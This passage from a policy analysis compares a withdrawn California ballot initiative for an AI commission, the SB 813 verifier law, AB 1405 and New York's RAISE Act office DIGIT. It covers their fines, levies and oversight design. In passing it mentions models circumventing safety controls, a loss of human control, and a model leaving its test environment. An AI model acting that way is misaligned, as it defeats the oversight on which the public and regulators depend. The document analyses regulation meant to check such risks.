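Supporters of an agency could even use the last point, since a standing body can revise its rules every year, unlike a statute. But the working group that Newsom then convened led to SB 53, which he signed and which has no board. He seems to have been content without a dedicated agency in 2025, whatever he thought of the idea in principle. His September 2026 executive order revived other parts of SB 1047, as Kuang reported, but not the board.

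### A commission proposed by one citizen

The second proposal was a ballot initiative, A.G. File No. 25-0034. Its sole proponent was Alexander Oldham, who lives in the East Bay near San Francisco and had no experience of political campaigns. He filed it on 1 December 2025, amended it on 5 January 2026 and was cleared to gather signatures on 4 February, according to the California Secretary of State's *Proposed Initiative Enters Circulation* (2026). A companion measure would have created another commission for "public benefit AI companies", according to a second notice from the Secretary of State.

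Oldham needed 546,651 signatures within 180 days. Collecting them would have cost about $8.2 million at the 2024 average of $15.08 per required signature (Ballotpedia, 2025). He withdrew the proposal after three weeks, and *Withdrawal of 2011, Related to Artificial Intelligence Worker Protection* (Hackeling, 2026) notified county election officials on 26 February.

Oldham scrapped the measures and blamed pressure from OpenAI, according to SFist's *East Bay man scraps ballot measures due to pressure from OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI had complained to the Fair Political Practices Commission, which enforces California's campaign rules, and it had emerged that Oldham is the stepbrother of a senior Anthropic employee. Anthropic denied involvement and opposed the measures. Oldham said he had written them himself, with legal help from chatbots, and that the campaign was never serious. The proposed commission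 therefore never went to a public vote, and no legislative committee examined the text.

The measure covered a company only if it met three conditions. The company had to do substantial frontier research in California, with either its main research site or at least 100 relevant staff there. It had to meet two of six size criteria, such as a valuation above $10 billion or AI revenue above $500 million a year. Its systems also had to exceed a capability threshold, which the commission would set by regulation and review every year. A well-funded company with no sales could therefore be subject to the full set of duties, unlike under SB 53.

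The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act* (Oldham, 2026) would give the commission seven members on staggered six-year terms. The governor would appoint three, subject to Senate confirmation. The attorney general would appoint two, and the Senate Rules Committee and the Speaker of the Assembly would appoint one each. Every member would need proven expertise in a relevant field, such as AI safety, the economics of technological change or corporate governance, and a record of working in the public interest. Unlike the members of SB 1047's board, they could lose their seats only for cause, such as neglect or bias towards the companies.

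The initiative's conflict-of-interest rules barred anyone from serving on the commission who had held a senior role at a covered company in the previous three years, or had received more than $100,000 from such companies in any one of those years. Commissioners also could not work for a covered company for five years after leaving. These rules would protect the commission from capture but exclude nearly everyone who had recently helped to build a frontier model. The initiative tried to make up for this by letting the commission pay its technical staff more than normal state salaries.

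### Certification, delays and emergency orders

A covered company would have had to register within 90 days of the law taking effect and submit a "protection plan" addressing job losses, safety risks, loss of human control, damage to democracy and dangerous concentration of power.

Each year the commission would compare each company's plan with the best practices that at least one covered company had already put into effect, and certify the companies that matched them. A certified company would only have to give 14 days' notice before a "capability expansion", such as training a much larger model or letting a system work alone for longer. The commission could not stop the expansion except in an emergency.

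An uncertified company had to give 45 days' notice, describe the likely harms and say what it would do about them. The commission could then delay the expansion for up to 180 days, but only if it found in writing that:

- the company's plan was materially inadequate for at least one kind of harm;
- a certified company of comparable scale had shown that better practice was feasible;
- the deficiency created a material risk of harm;
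- a delay was needed to keep the company from overtaking certified competitors with better protections.

The company could end the delay early by fixing the problem. This design addresses a common complaint about safety rules, that officials will demand things nobody knows how to do. It also means the commission could not hold companies to a higher standard than the best one already met. If every leading developer monitored its agents badly, the commission could not delay any of them for it, and the initiative expressly barred it from delaying the whole industry. The admissions by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in 2026 suggest that such shared weaknesses are a real possibility.

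The commission's power to delay expansions would have depended on having enough specialists to meet its deadlines. If it did not object or ask for more information in time, the company could go ahead. Within 45 days, officials would have had to read the company's notice, draft an assessment of the harms, give the company 15 days to respond and finalize their findings.

Most of these limits did not apply to emergency orders. The commission could issue one with immediate effect if it had substantial evidence of a clear and present danger of catastrophic harm, an imminent loss of human control, or "active circumvention of required safety controls". The order would lapse after 14 days unless the commission held a hearing, and it could then be extended by up to 60 days. Until the commission wrote its own definition, catastrophic harm included ten deaths or a day-long failure of essential services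 for more than 100,000 Californians, a much lower threshold than the one in SB 53. The Hugging Face attack might have met the test for circumvention, though it is unclear from the text whether the company or the model has to do the circumventing.

Some of the interim rules would have become outdated. One counted a 20% improvement on any of four named tests of knowledge, coding and mathematics as a capability expansion. A model that scores above 84% cannot improve by 20%, and leading models had passed that score on all four tests by 2025. Other criteria, including one for computing power, would still have covered most new models, and the commission would have had to update the list at least once a year.

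### Fines and prison terms

The commission could subpoena evidence and audit a company's California operations, with help from outside evaluators it had certified. In the earlier example of a developer that skipped a promised biological weapons test, officials could have asked for the test results without waiting for an employee to come forward.

The fines depended mostly on "California-derived revenue", meaning gross revenue from customers or users in the state. For a company with $2 billion in such revenue, the maximum fines would have been as follows.

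| Violation | Maximum fine | If the violation lasted a year |
|---|---|---|
| Expanding a system against a delay or emergency order | 20% of California-derived revenue during the violation | $400 million |
| Material breach of the protection plan or certification conditions | 15% of California-derived revenue during the violation | $300 million |
| Material misrepresentation to the commission | 10% of California-derived revenue | $200 million |
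| Failure to file a required report | $50,000 a day | $18.25 million |
| Any other violation | $50 million | $50 million |

The first two figures are much smaller for shorter violations. Suppose the developer that skipped the test earns a tenth of its $20 billion revenue in California and corrects the problem after a month. The 15% fine could then reach about $25 million, which is far less than $300 million but 25 times the maximum SB 53 allows for one violation.

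Executives who knowingly authorized a violation, or knowingly failed to prevent one, could have owed up to $1 million each and lost the pay they received during the violation. Three kinds of deliberate conduct would have been felonies, with prison terms of two to six years: defying an emergency order in a way that created a substantial risk of catastrophe, lying to the commission about a system's capabilities or safeguards, and destroying or hiding evidence that the commission had told the company to keep. A whistleblowing employee whose original information led to a $400 million fine would have received $60 million to $100 million once the company paid.

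### What the commission would have cost

On 20 January 2026, the California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), which advises the legislature on budgets, and the governor's Director of Finance sent the attorney general a joint estimate of "tens of millions of dollars annually" in added state costs, with no breakdown or narrower range. The lower end would be several times the $2 million a year that the Department of Justice once expected to need for SB 53.

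The estimate covers pay for commissioners, staff and specialists, as well as rulemaking, investigations, audits and enforcement. It also includes routine work such as registering companies and reviewing their plans, and extra cases for the Department of Justice and the courts. Much of the cost follows from how the initiative distributed power. The regulator could delay a valuable product, but companies could challenge most of its important decisions in court, so it would need written findings that could survive a lawsuit. The initiative also required at least ten sets of regulations, with yearly reviews of the main technical definitions.

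The SB 69 estimate works out at about $250,000 per post, including consultants. At that rate, a $30 million budget would pay for roughly 120 people. The real number would probably be lower, because the commission would compete with AI companies for some of its staff and would have other expenses.

The commission was meant to cost the General Fund nothing in the long run. Companies would pay a registration fee, which the commission would credit against their first annual levy. The fee ranged from $250,000 to $5 million, with the highest amount for companies with more than $1 billion in California-derived revenue. If the fees didn't cover the commission's startup costs, the state could lend it up to $10 million from the General Fund. The commission would have to repay the loan with interest within three years of the first levies.

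The loan would have covered a gap in timing, since the commission had to be working within 180 days and a company might argue in court that the law did not apply to it. But the loan would not have added to the commission's income. Three companies with $2 billion each in California-derived revenue would pay $15 million in fees and, because of the credit, at most another $15 million when the first levy fell due. Repaying the full loan would then take an amount equal to one company's levy for a year.

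### Whether a few companies could fund their own regulator

The yearly levy was at most 0.5% of California-derived revenue, with a minimum of $50,000 and a maximum of $20 million per company. A company with $2 billion in such revenue would pay up to $10 million, one-fortieth of its maximum fine. Three such companies could just cover a $30 million budget if the commission charged the full rate, but a small change in which companies pay could leave a shortfall.

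| Companies paying | Most the levy could raise | Compared with a $30 million budget |
|---|---|---|
| Three with $2 billion each | $30 million | Balanced |
| Three with $1.5 billion each | $22.5 million | $7.5 million short |
| Two with $2 billion each | $20 million | $10 million short |
| Two with $2 billion and two with $4 billion or more | $60 million | $30 million over |

The Legislative Analyst's Office did not predict how many companies would pay, and called this one of the main uncertainties. The initiative's definition of revenue reduces that uncertainty because it isn't limited to AI products. Google and Meta both do frontier research in California and sell a lot of advertising there. If each has more than $4 billion in California revenue, which seems likely, they would together pay up to $40 million. The same definition would expose them to fines of $800 million or more for a year-long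 violation, even if their AI products earned little.

SB 1047's July draft handled the risk of having too few fee-paying companies better than the initiative did. It tied fees to the division's reasonable costs, so if one of three companies paying equal fees left, the other two could each be charged 50% more. Under the initiative, a company already paying the top rate could not be charged more to make up for another's departure. The legislature could have raised the rate by a two-thirds vote in each house, but that would have been a slow way to close a budget gap.

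A levy also makes a regulator depend on the companies it oversees. If a company pays a third of their salaries, officials may hesitate to take a step that would shrink its revenue or drive it out of the state. The usual reply is that a levy is compulsory and follows a formula, so a company cannot withhold it after an unwelcome decision, as a donor could. New York accepted this argument when it made large frontier developers pay for DIGIT. As a further protection, the initiative required voters to approve any amendment that weakened enforcement or the commission's authority.

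A regulator paid for from the General Fund still wouldn't be independent of AI companies. Walters (2026), in *Artificial intelligence fears and profits play yin-and-yang roles in California politics*, argues that the state's politicians want tougher rules while relying on proceeds from AI stocks to support the budget. A tax-funded regulator would face this pressure through the legislature, where it would also have to compete for money. On balance, a levy looks like the safer source, provided enough companies pay it.

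Fines under the initiative would have gone into the commission's own fund, so a commission short of money would have had a reason to find violations. One $400 million fine would have paid for ten years of a $30 million annual budget, even if a quarter of the fine went to a whistleblower. Companies would surely have raised this conflict of interest in court. Sending fines to the General Fund would have removed the motive without weakening deterrence. The initiative also listed "core provisions" that should survive if courts struck down the rest. The list included the commission but not the levy, so a court could have struck down the levy and left the commission without funding.

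Opponents of SB 1047 mainly warned that companies would leave California. CalChamber's *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy, State Industry Leadership, Study Concludes* (2024) said that substantial parts of the state's AI-related industries would close or move away if the bill passed. It relied on a study by Encina Advisors (2024), which said more cautiously in one passage that relocation to other states "could be attractive". The study also estimated that one AI-related industry paid $1.86 billion in state income taxes in 2023. However, the industry code used for that figure covers research across the physical, engineering and life sciences, so much of the money has little to do with frontier AI.

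Events since then give the warning little support. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, said that SB 53 could also push AI development out of the state, but California received a large amount of venture capital in the law's first year. This is only weak evidence about the commission, because SB 53 requires much less of companies. The Legislative Analyst's Office said it was uncertain whether the initiative would change companies' research or investment, or reduce tax revenue.

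The levy alone is unlikely to persuade a company to move. A $10 million levy equals the pay of about 46 employees at the average wage in Encina Advisors' study, about $216,000, and a frontier developer would spend far more than that on relocating its researchers. A six-month delay to a major model or a possible prison sentence is a much stronger reason to leave. The initiative also made leaving more attractive because it covered only companies with substantial research in California. A developer could have escaped the commission by moving its laboratories to Texas, and kept selling to Californians, if it gave 90 days' notice and met any conditions the commission set for the move.

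A better draft would cover any company that sells access to frontier models in California, wherever its researchers work. The initiative already based its levy and largest fines on sales in the state, so with this change a company could escape them only by giving up its Californian customers.

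## California's SB 813: a planned commission replaced by private verifiers

In 2026, California's legislature considered SB 813, a bill by State Senator Jerry McNerney that proposed a much weaker kind of AI commission. It would have written voluntary safety standards, with no power to fine a company or delay a model. The commission was still in the bill when it passed the full Senate and two Assembly committees, but was removed six days before the final votes. The law that Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 relies instead on independent verification organizations (IVOs), outside assessors that AI companies can choose to hire.

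### How the bill changed

SB 813 began in February 2025 as a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep patient records. McNerney replaced the text a month later. The new version would have had the attorney general designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI models and applications. Certification would have protected companies from nearly all lawsuits over injuries and property damage, unless they had caused the harm on purpose.

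The Senate Judiciary Committee gave an example in April 2025 of what this could mean. A company notices serious safety problems in the certified software that drives its cars but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one kills a pedestrian. Under the bill, the family could not have won damages from the company or the software's developer. Companies would also have had a reason not to look for dangers, because knowing about a danger might make the harm seem intentional.

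McNerney agreed to reduce the protection to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could overcome with contrary evidence. The Senate Appropriations Committee then held the bill from May 2025 until January 2026.

The January version dropped the presumption and added a commission inside the Government Operations Agency, which manages much of the state's internal administration. The commission would have designated the private assessors, now called IVOs, for three years at a time and could have charged them fees to cover its costs.

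In June, McNerney moved the commission to the Business and Consumer Services Agency. This new consumer protection agency opened on 1 July 2026 under Rohit Chopra, a former director of the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The commission now had seven members and a harder job, because it had to write the standards itself. Minimum compliance standards would have tested whether an AI system met state law's requirements. Advanced safety standards, in which IVOs would have specialized, would have tested whether it went well beyond them.

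| Version | Who would approve the private assessors | Who would write the standards | Effect in court | Fees from assessors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Attorney general | Each assessor, within minimum rules set by the attorney general | Presumption of reasonable care | Yes |
| January 2026 | Commission in the Government Operations Agency | Each assessor, with the commission reviewing its plan | None specified | Yes |
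| July 2026 | Business and Consumer Services Agency, using the commission's criteria | Commission | An audit is relevant but not conclusive | No |
| Enacted | Government Operations Agency | Each assessor proposes its own methods | An audit is relevant but not conclusive | No |

### When and why the commission disappeared

The Assembly Appropriations Committee approved SB 813 by 11 votes to 3 on 13 August 2026, with the commission still in the bill. The committee's *Suspense File Hearing* (2026) lists only one change, the removal of "contingency language" that had made SB 813 depend on a companion bill, AB 1405. On 24 August, McNerney's own amendments deleted the commission and gave a reduced set of duties to the Government Operations Agency. According to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026), the Assembly passed the bill by 67 votes to 6 on 30 August, and the Senate approved the changes the same day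 with no votes against.

The legislature's later analyses don't explain the change, so any reason given for it is an inference. Cost is the obvious candidate, since fiscal staff had estimated earlier in August that the commission would probably cost tens of millions of dollars. Although the Assembly Appropriations Committee, which exists largely to stop bills the state can't afford, let the commission through, McNerney may still have worried that Newsom would object to the cost.

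California's Department of Technology had also complained that SB 813 overlapped with its advisory role under SB 53. According to the Assembly Appropriations Committee's analysis of 5 August, the department feared that the two laws would produce competing recommendations and that two state bodies would consult the same people about similar issues. Moving the work to the Government Operations Agency, which includes the department, would help with coordination. But McNerney could have moved the commission there too, so the complaint doesn't explain why he deleted it.

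Deleting the commission answered one objection from business groups, which did not want California to write its own standards. By 30 August, the Senate's analysis listed only one opponent, the Business Software Alliance, while Anthropic had joined Fathom, the nonprofit behind the bill, and the advocacy group Encode in support. The short list of opponents looks like the result of a compromise, though others may not have written again in the last week of the session.

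### What the fiscal estimates covered

Fiscal staff produced estimates at several stages, but two of the most important votes took place without a usable one.

| Date | Work | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Department of Justice designates certifiers | Unknown, potentially significant |
| May 2025 | Courts hear cases involving the presumption of reasonable care | Unknown; about $10,500 per court day, possibly hundreds of thousands of dollars in total |
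| January 2026 | Commission in the Government Operations Agency | No new estimate |
| August 2026 | Commission in the Business and Consumer Services Agency | Unknown ongoing costs, "likely totaling tens of millions of dollars" |
| August 2026 | Attorney general's seat on the commission | Minor, probably absorbable |
| August 2026 | Department of Justice, if a separate bill, AB 1709, also became law | $617,000 in the first year, then $1.12 million a year |
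| August 2026 | Business and Consumer Services Agency, if AB 1709 created its own commission | None, because that commission would do the work |
| Late August 2026 | The final bill | Unknown |

The first two estimates come from the Senate Appropriations Committee. The Senate's floor analysis reprinted them unchanged when the full Senate voted on the commission in January 2026, although the attorney general would no longer designate anyone. Senators therefore approved the commission, 31 to 7, without an estimate of its cost. At the end of August, the Senate's analysis gave the cost of the commission, which was no longer in the bill, and the Assembly's analysis listed the cost of the final version as "Unknown".

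The estimate of tens of millions of dollars covered contracted AI experts to turn working groups' advice into standards, an online portal, office space, and staff to run meetings, take the standards through formal rulemaking and keep them up to date. It deserves some suspicion because state fiscal officials gave the same rough figure for the commission in the 2025 ballot initiative, which would have had much broader powers. Either writing standards for every kind of AI is surprisingly expensive, or fiscal staff use "tens of millions" when they expect a new AI body to be costly but can't estimate the amount.

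If AB 1709 had created its e-Safety Advisory Commission, the commission would have taken over the standards work. The Department of Justice estimated that its own costs would be higher in that case.

The final law appropriates no money and grants no power to charge IVOs a fee, so the Government Operations Agency must use its existing staff or compete for money from the General Fund.

### The law as enacted

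As enacted, SB 813 requires the agency to publish, by 1 January 2028, what an IVO must put in its application, the criteria for designating one, and the procedures for suspending or removing one. Newsom's executive order of September 2026 brought the deadline for the criteria and application procedures forward to 1 May 2027. An applicant must describe its qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods it plans to use. The agency must consider whether the applicant has enough technical staff, can assess the risks of an AI system, and is independent of the companies it assesses.

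The law distinguishes IVOs from ordinary AI auditors, who check whether a company has the internal controls it needs to comply with state law. An IVO must have shown that it can assess the risks of the AI system itself. In the earlier example, a developer promised to test whether its models could help someone make biological weapons. An auditor could check whether the developer had a procedure for the test and followed it, while an IVO could run its own test.

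CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reported that SB 813 and AB 1405 are meant to prevent AI companies from being the only judges of their own technology. But SB 813 does not require companies to hire a private verifier, so a company that doesn't hire one can remain the only judge of its technology.

An IVO may not depend on the assessed company for its operations or management, and the company may not control its conclusions. It may accept payment at reasonable market rates, as long as neither the payment nor the amount depends on the result. The agency's procedures for suspending an IVO must take account of:

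- failure to follow appropriate standards;
- material misrepresentations in its application, audit reports or required disclosures;
- conflicts of interest that impair its independence;
- inadequate documentation;
- conduct that casts doubt on its integrity, objectivity or competence;
- lapses in cybersecurity, a serious concern for an organization that may have access to unreleased models.

SB 813 sets no fine for an IVO that misleads the public, so the strongest penalty it lets the agency impose is ending the IVO's designation.

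The agency must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and report their findings to the legislature. Each IVO must report every year on its standards and methods and on changes to its governance, funding and application, but it does not have to tell the state what it found. Earlier versions of the bill would have required yearly reports on the overall results of assessments, the fixes assessors prescribed and whether companies made them.

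An IVO hired by the developer in the example might well discover that the promised test never took place. SB 813 would not require the IVO to inform the attorney general, and the developer could insist on confidentiality in the contract. The bill also would not give IVOs the right to see a developer's models or records. The audit requirement dropped from SB 53 would have given auditors any materials they reasonably needed and sent the results to the attorney general.

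An assessment could still matter if someone sues, claiming that an AI system harmed them. The fact that the system was audited under a standard "identified under this chapter" is relevant but does not decide the case. The developer could cite the audit to argue that it had been careful, and the person suing could argue that the audit missed the problem. Failing to meet such a standard does not by itself make a company liable.

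The phrase "identified under this chapter" made more sense when a commission was going to publish standards. The final law only requires the agency to "identify and consider" existing standards when it writes its criteria, so it is unclear which standards would count in court. The Business Software Alliance complained about this ambiguity and warned that companies might feel compelled to buy audits that are supposed to be voluntary. The complaint about ambiguity is fair, and publishing a list of the relevant standards would resolve it.

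### AB 1405's registry of auditors

Newsom signed AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, on the same day as SB 813. It requires the state to set up a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, though Newsom's executive order appears to bring the preparations forward to 1 December 2027. The law also sets standards for auditors' independence, transparency and integrity, according to CBS News.

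A June 2026 press release from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, *Sen. McNerney and Asm. Bauer-Kahan Partner on AI Safety Standards and Verification*, explained how the two bills were supposed to fit together. The commission would write the standards, and the registry would list the auditors who could check AI systems against them. To be listed, an auditor would have to meet rules on ethics and financial independence. Without the commission, the state will have a list of auditors and a smaller group of designated IVOs, but no state body responsible for writing a common standard for them to apply.

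The two laws address a problem that had repeatedly stopped California from requiring audits. Legislators removed audit requirements from SB 53 and from bills on health care AI and companion chatbots before passing or advancing them. The California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups opposed an earlier version of AB 1405, arguing that the AI auditing field was "virtually non-existent". They wanted auditors to have professional standards, a duty of confidentiality and legal consequences for misconduct. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of rules about who may audit and how, not a lack of interest.

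A registry can address part of that objection. Companies and courts can check who has met the state's conditions, and the state can remove anyone who breaks them. But a registry can't create experienced auditors. Legislators have hesitated to require audits because there are so few auditors, yet the shortage is partly a result of not requiring audits, since few people will build a business around audits that no one has to buy. Illinois has chosen to require audits before there are many auditors.

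### Who would have had the expertise

The Assembly committee took seriously the Chamber of Commerce's objection that seven commissioners could not master every field that uses AI. It suggested that McNerney either give the commission more staff by integrating it more fully into the agency that housed it, or let working groups draft each standard and make recommendations to the commissioners.

Both suggestions reflect how commissions normally work. Specialists usually prepare proposals and commissioners choose between them, which seven people can do without being experts in every field. The Chamber's argument is much stronger against a commission with no staff, and the bill did not say how many employees this one would have. It also did not limit the commission to frontier models. A commission that also had to write standards for hospital software and hiring tools would have needed far more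 specialists than one that dealt only with catastrophic risk.

The Chamber's second objection was that SB 813 did not say whether the commission had to follow the state's normal rulemaking process, with public comment and court review, or whether its standards were only advisory. The Assembly committee suggested using that process, which is fairer to companies but slower. The delay would have weakened one of the main arguments for the commission, that it could revise its standards faster than the legislature can revise a statute.

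Even without the commission, the state needs technical expertise. Officials at the Government Operations Agency no longer have to write tests for AI models, but they must decide whether an applicant's tests are any good. An official who can't tell a thorough test for biological weapons risk from a superficial one will have to rely on the applicant's reputation and staff list. The Chamber raised a similar concern in 2025, when it argued that the attorney general's office lacked the technical expertise to approve certifiers.

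### Who would have had control

The June version let the governor appoint five of the seven commissioners. The other two seats belonged to the attorney general and the president of the California Board of Accountancy, or their representatives. Encode asked for the legislature to appoint "a meaningful share" of the members, so that no branch of government would have too much influence. McNerney agreed to give one appointment each to the Speaker of the Assembly and the Senate Rules Committee. The same amendments replaced the board president with an accountant appointed by the governor, so the governor still chose four of the seven members.

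The final law gives decisions about IVOs to an agency whose head the governor appoints. The legislature receives reports but has no role in choosing who designates IVOs. Encode supported the law even though it gives the governor more control than the version Encode had wanted to change.

McNerney's rules on industry influence changed even more. Under the January version of the bill, a commissioner could not work for a company that developed or deployed AI, could not own shares in an AI company except through a fund, and had to wait a year after leaving before working for an IVO. These conditions were strict for what was presumably a part-time position, paying $100 per day of work plus expenses. In June, McNerney removed all these rules and reserved two of the seven seats for businesses that develop or deploy AI.

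There is a case for giving companies a role, since they know most about how their models behave. TechNet argued in 2025 that the original scheme would produce impractical standards if it left the industry out. But companies can share that knowledge through working groups without voting on the standards that assessors will apply to them. The enacted law includes their engineers in the working groups, and in this respect it protects better against capture than the June version did.

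The amendments of 24 August barred an IVO from having any "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the company it assessed. Read strictly, this could have disqualified an assessor that earned much of its income from one developer. Two days later, further amendments removed "financial" and expressly allowed payment at market rates.

The ban on paying for a particular result prevents crude corruption, such as a bonus for a favorable report, but it doesn't stop a developer from hiring a different IVO the next year. The Senate Judiciary Committee warned in 2025 that certifiers competing for business would have an incentive to lower their standards, and that warning applies to IVOs too. An IVO with four clients that each pay it $5 million a year would lose a quarter of its income if one of them left over a bad report, even if that client had paid for the report in full.

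SB 813 does not guarantee any part of the better arrangement that Anthropic, which supported the bill, had proposed in its June 2026 policy framework. The framework suggested government funding or a shared pool of money, so that evaluators would not depend on any one developer. It also called for evaluators to see unredacted risk reports, test the most capable models and publish their criticisms.

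### Regulatory markets in theory and practice

IVOs are based on a theory called "regulatory markets". In its full form, the government decides what outcomes it wants, such as a very low chance that a model helps someone build a biological weapon. It then licenses private organizations to work out how to achieve and check those outcomes, and requires each company to hire one. Competition should make these organizations faster and better informed than a government department, while the threat of losing their license should stop them from competing by being lenient.

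Fathom argues that IVOs can update their tests as the technology changes and that they put technical experts in charge. It also says that companies will compete to earn verification because it gives them a market advantage, and that other states could recognize California's IVOs, which would create something like a national standard without Congress. A federal draft bill would also license IVOs.

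The first two claims are plausible because a private organization can change a test without a vote or a formal rulemaking, and it can pay specialists more than a state agency normally can. The claim about competition is much weaker, at least under SB 813, because the law leaves out two central parts of the theory. California has not specified what level of safety an IVO should verify, and no company has to hire one.

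The original bill gave companies a strong reason to pay for certification by protecting them in court. McNerney had good reason to remove that protection, but nothing of similar value replaced it. TechNet complained in January 2026 that the scheme "lacks clear incentives". Developers with strong safeguards may still want an IVO's approval to show to customers, but those that have skimped on safeguards, whose models most need outside assessment, have the least reason to seek it.

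This could change if most leading developers were verified, because a company without verification would then look suspicious to customers, insurers and juries. The Business Software Alliance warns that voluntary audits could become a "de facto expectation", an outcome that supporters of SB 813 should want.

Even then, companies would compete to be safer only if customers could tell a strict IVO from a lenient one. If every IVO's approval looks the same from outside, a developer will prefer the one that is cheapest and asks the fewest questions. The annual reports on methods may help experts compare IVOs, if they are specific and redactions do not remove the important parts. The June version would have made comparison easier, because the commission would have published common standards for all IVOs.

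The market will also be small at first. Fathom, which sponsored the bill, told the Senate Judiciary Committee in 2025 that only a handful of organizations, including itself, were likely to qualify as certifiers. With so few certifiers and frontier developers, each certifier will depend heavily on each client, and the state may hesitate to suspend an IVO it can't easily replace. Fathom's expected role as a certifier also gave it an interest in the bill's success. Its arguments may still be right, but legislators should have discounted its predictions about how well the market would work.

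Fathom's comparisons with other industries support only part of its case. It cites the Financial Accounting Standards Board, the cybersecurity frameworks of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and LEED, the green building rating system. The accounting board writes the rules for companies' financial reports, and separate firms audit the reports. This arrangement is closer to the commission that McNerney deleted than to an IVO that chooses its own methods. NIST is a federal agency, so its frameworks are not an example of private regulation. LEED is a closer match because it is voluntary and rewards buildings that exceed the legal minimum, but a green building that performs worse than expected does not put thousands of outsiders at risk.

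Credit ratings are a more worrying comparison. Before the 2008 financial crisis, issuers of mortgage securities paid the agencies that rated them, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later collapsed. The agencies' reputations were supposed to keep them honest, but investors discovered the errors too late. A lenient IVO could likewise approve weak safeguards against catastrophic AI risks for years without any visible consequence, so neither its customers nor the state would learn from experience that its approval meant little.

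The Assembly committee's examples of useful audits also came from people the audited company had not hired. Journalists at ProPublica found racial bias in a program that predicts reoffending, and Twitter users noticed that the company's photo-cropping tool favored white faces. These investigators could publish what they found without fear of losing a client. But they had to work from public records or visible results, whereas an IVO could in principle test an unreleased model and question the people who built it. That access is the best argument for IVOs, but under SB 813 it depends on the developer's consent.

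The state's November 2026 proposals would fix some of these weaknesses, if the legislature adopts them. IVOs would have common standards, and a developer could no longer keep a bad result to itself. But developers would still pay the IVOs that assess them. The state could address this by collecting the fees and assigning an IVO to each developer, or by requiring developers to change IVOs every few years.

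## New York's RAISE Act: a new office inside the financial regulator

New York has gone further than California towards a dedicated agency for frontier developers. Its new oversight office, DIGIT, is part of the Department of Financial Services (DFS), which supervises the state's banks and insurers. When the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, DIGIT will be able to write regulations on what developers must report and charge them for its running costs. None of the California offices that carry out SB 53 can do either to the same extent. But the act doesn't let DIGIT demand a company's internal records or sue a company for violating its safety framework. The power to sue belongs to the attorney general, Letitia James, who announced her own AI unit on 17 November 2026.

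### From a signed bill to a named office

The legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December after lawmakers agreed to amend it. In her signing memorandum, which Davis Wright Tremaine quotes, she complained that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments replaced the bill's main provisions with text much closer to SB 53. The second chamber passed them on 11 March 2026 and Hochul signed them on 27 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

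The amended act refers to DIGIT only as an office within DFS that reports to the superintendent, the department's head. The name comes from Hochul's State of the State address of 13 January 2026, which proposed a "central, authoritative body for digital safety and technological governance", as reported in National Law Review's *New York Governor Unveils New AI Agenda* (2026). That body would also coordinate the state's work on social media, algorithmic pricing, AI-generated performers and chatbots. In July 2026 the governor's office said DIGIT would first focus on large frontier developers, according to a release carried in EIN Presswire's *In the Finger Lakes Region, Governor Hochul Highlights First Statewide Moratorium*.

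DIGIT is therefore a dedicated agency, but it may not remain one. If it also takes on children's online safety and pricing algorithms, its small staff will have to divide their time, and complaints about those subjects will probably arrive far more often than reports about frontier models. The RAISE Act does protect the funding, because its levy on developers can cover only the cost of administering the act.

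### What DIGIT can require

The text published by the New York State Senate divides the work as follows.

| Task | DIGIT | Attorney general |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Collects disclosure statements and publishes a list of the companies that filed them | No role |
| Incident reports and risk summaries | Receives them, reviews the incident reports and may forward both | Receives what DIGIT forwards |
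| Regulations | May issue them, including on reporting | No role |
| Getting company records | No power in the act | Must rely on investigative powers in other laws |
| Fines | $1,000 a day for a missing or false disclosure statement, after a hearing | Can sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one |
| Stopping a release | No power in the act | No power in the act |

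A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the levy. The statement gives the company's names, addresses and main owners, along with three people officials can contact. A privately held company must list everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did so in the previous five years. Companies renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or the model changes owner. This registration is not a license, because DIGIT cannot turn a company away for having weak safeguards.

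The act covers models that are developed, deployed or operating wholly or partly in New York, so a developer can't avoid it by keeping its laboratories in California or Texas. The withdrawn California ballot initiative lacked this protection.

Large frontier developers must also send DIGIT a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, by default every three months. California lets a company set another reasonable schedule for itself, but in New York DIGIT must agree to the change. DFS guidance already specifies quarterly deadlines, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

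Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, but when the deadline starts running may matter more than its length. It starts when a developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, so a company can't postpone its report by leaving an internal investigation unfinished.

New York copied California's definitions of the four kinds of critical safety incident almost word for word. So the Hugging Face attack, which was probably not reportable under SB 53, would probably not have been reportable under the RAISE Act either.

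### How far DIGIT's regulations could go

DIGIT may be able to close that gap without waiting for the legislature. The act lets it adopt regulations "as needed" and "consider" additional reporting or publication requirements that would promote safety and transparency. For example, it could ask for more information after a critical safety incident, or require companies to submit their frameworks, which the act only requires them to publish. DIGIT could use the same power to require a short report whenever a model leaves its test environment or enters an outsider's computers, even if no one is hurt.

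A developer might object to such a rule because legislators defined reportable incidents themselves and meant to leave lesser ones out. DIGIT would have to answer that it was asking for a different kind of report, and a court might have to decide. A developer might also argue that DIGIT may only "consider" such a rule, not adopt it. That argument looks weak, because the power to consider requirements would be pointless if DIGIT could never impose them.

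Regulations could also make frameworks more useful. The act requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it handles each required topic, and DIGIT could define what counts as detail. For instance, it could require a company to name its tests, say when it will run them and state which results would delay a release. Those commitments would be much easier to check than a promise to "consult external experts".

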